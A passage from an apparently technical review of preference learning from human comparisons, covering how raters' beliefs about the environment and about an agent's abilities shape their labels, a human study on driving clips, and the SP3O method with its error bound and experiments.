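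A designer could also keep the regret model and give it the rater's beliefs, calculating V* and Q* as if the corridor wrapped around. This requires knowing what the rater believes. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) learns a person's beliefs about transitions from how they act in training tasks with known rewards, then uses those beliefs to infer what the person wants in new tasks. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) infers preferences and false beliefs together from movements in a small grid, and finds that a few actions often fit several sets of preferences. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) considers the general problem of inferring both a person's reward function and their way of planning from the same actions, and argues that favoring the simplest explanation is not enough to separate them.

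Marklund and Van Roy think learning from comparisons may require weaker assumptions than learning from actions, because a clip shows results as well as choices. For example, walking toward a shortcut that doesn't exist reveals a person's plan, but a rater who watches someone else do this can also react to the failure. This is plausible, but no experiment has tested bootstrapped return on human raters.

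### Beliefs about what the agent can do

A rater can understand the environment perfectly and still be wrong about the agent's abilities. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but if a rater prefers it and the trained car drives clumsily, the car may go over the edge.

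Their belief-based preference model replaces A* with the advantage under an imagined policy, π_belief, which is how the rater expects the agent to behave after training:

score(σ) = Σ γᵗ A^π_belief(sₜ, aₜ).

If the rater imagines a perfect agent, this is the regret model.

The team also asks what raters should believe. It defines the ideal belief as the one that would lead raters to label a given set of clips in the way that produces the best policy after training. If the labels are unlimited and free of error and the agent can carry out any policy, raters should assume perfect behavior, as the regret model does. Otherwise, the team argues, they should judge accurately what the agent will be able to do. If a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected return, which is 10 when δ is 1 and γ is 0.9. This result assumes error-free comparisons of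 one-step clips and an agent that follows all of them. The proof also treats the ideal belief as if it gave the trained policy's true action values, which the definition doesn't guarantee.

The team tested this on a seven-by-seven grid with a goal worth 200 and two cliff cells worth −200. The agent sometimes acts at random, and a simulated rater assumes it does so at a certain rate, which may be wrong. The agent learned from the rater's labels through CPL. The table gives its average return.

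| Random actions the rater assumes | Agent acts randomly 0% of the time | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result for three of the four agents. The exception was the agent with 10% random actions, for which assuming perfection worked better. Assuming perfection lost only 0.4 and 1.1 points with the two clumsiest agents, while assuming clumsiness lost 4.4 to 6.2 points with the perfect agent. In this grid, perfection was the safest single assumption for a rater who didn't know how clumsy the agent was, although Dandekar and colleagues emphasize that assuming an optimal agent can be a mistake.

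They also ran a study with people that comes close to the experiment that would test policy-labeled preference learning. Before comparing any clips, some participants watched a simulated car drive well and overtake safely. Others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving on the same route, but one car drove faster and with less room for error. For example, one car overtook a slow driver while the other stayed behind.

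Participants who had seen crashes favored cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In random pairings of one person from each group, the person who had seen crashes gave the more cautious answers about two-thirds of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The team recruited 259 people, kept 146 after attention checks and analyzed 46 per group. The analysis included only answers that participants gave with extremely high reported confidence.

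The study shows that footage of an agent can change how people judge later clips. It is less clear that beliefs about the agent caused this, since a video of crashes might also make people care more about safety. To check, the team asked participants which skills the car still needed. GPT-4 found more safety concerns in the answers of those who had seen the crashes, which supports the team's explanation but doesn't rule out the other. The study also didn't measure whether the belief-based model predicts choices better than regret does.

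Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an agent's known limits and showing them footage of its current behavior before they compare clips. They add that the footage should be representative, because a selection that hides failures would manipulate raters instead of informing them. This is easy to do while an agent is training, but early footage may make raters underestimate what the agent will eventually be able to do.

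### Judging only the agent in the clip

SP3O, which Assmus and colleagues published in August 2026, asks raters only for a rough forecast of how the agent they are watching will get on. For a clip with L actions, the score is

Σ γᵗrₜ over the first L − 1 actions + γᴸ⁻¹ [Q^π(s, a) + ξ],

where s and a are the last state and action, π is the agent's current policy and ξ is the rater's error, which can be no larger than some limit ν. Like regret, this score looks past the end of the clip, but like partial return, it gives the agent credit for a good starting position.

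Suppose a rater who follows this model compares single steps from cell 3 of the corridor. If the agent almost always steps right, the step right scores −3 and the step left −5, so the rater prefers the step right with probability 0.88. If the agent steps left or right with equal probability, the step right scores −23 and the step left −37, and the rater is almost certain to prefer the step right. Raters still have to understand how the environment responds to the agent. A rater who believes in the shortcut behind the wall would badly misjudge any agent heading left.

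SP3O shows each pair of clips to several raters and converts the share of votes into a difference in scores, so that 88% for one clip becomes a difference of 2. It then makes the actions in the preferred clip more likely, in proportion to that difference, without learning a reward function or a value function. It doesn't try to learn what the raters believe, so their errors affect training directly.

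Longer clips reduce the weight of these errors. If raters watch N steps in total, the error in the estimated value of the policy is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

[1/(1 − γ)] √(L log(2/δ)/N) + γᴸ⁻¹ν.

The second term comes from the rater's forecast. With γ at 0.99, its factor falls from 0.96 for clips of 5 steps to 0.61 for clips of 50. The first term grows with clip length L, because fewer long clips fit in the same viewing time. In tests on a simulated running robot, the best clip length increased with total viewing time, as the formula predicts.

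Assmus and colleagues tested SP3O on three simulated robots against three other methods that also learn without a reward model but use comparisons of whole episodes. In the longest episodes, SP3O beat all three methods on every robot with at least one of the three clip lengths tried. However, the simulated rater's forecast was the reward the agent actually went on to collect. A label on a five-step clip could therefore include information about many steps the rater had supposedly not seen, while the comparison between methods counted only the steps shown. The rater also never made the systematic errors that mistaken beliefs would cause.

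The team acknowledges that the method's main limitation is the large number of votes it needs. With 1,000-step episodes and 50-step clips, the settings imply about 900 pairs per update and 50 votes per pair, or 4.5 million votes over 100 updates.

The team also used SP3O to make a language model's output less toxic, by comparing single sentences instead of whole continuations. SP3O did better than an online version of DPO and about as well as P3O, the method it extends. With longer continuations, SP3O reduced toxicity faster, while the other two methods reduced it more slowly. A toxicity classifier supplied the preferences by scoring each sentence by itself, without predicting what the model would write next. The result therefore supports comparing short pieces of text, but the experiment did not use the part of the preference model that accounts for what comes later.
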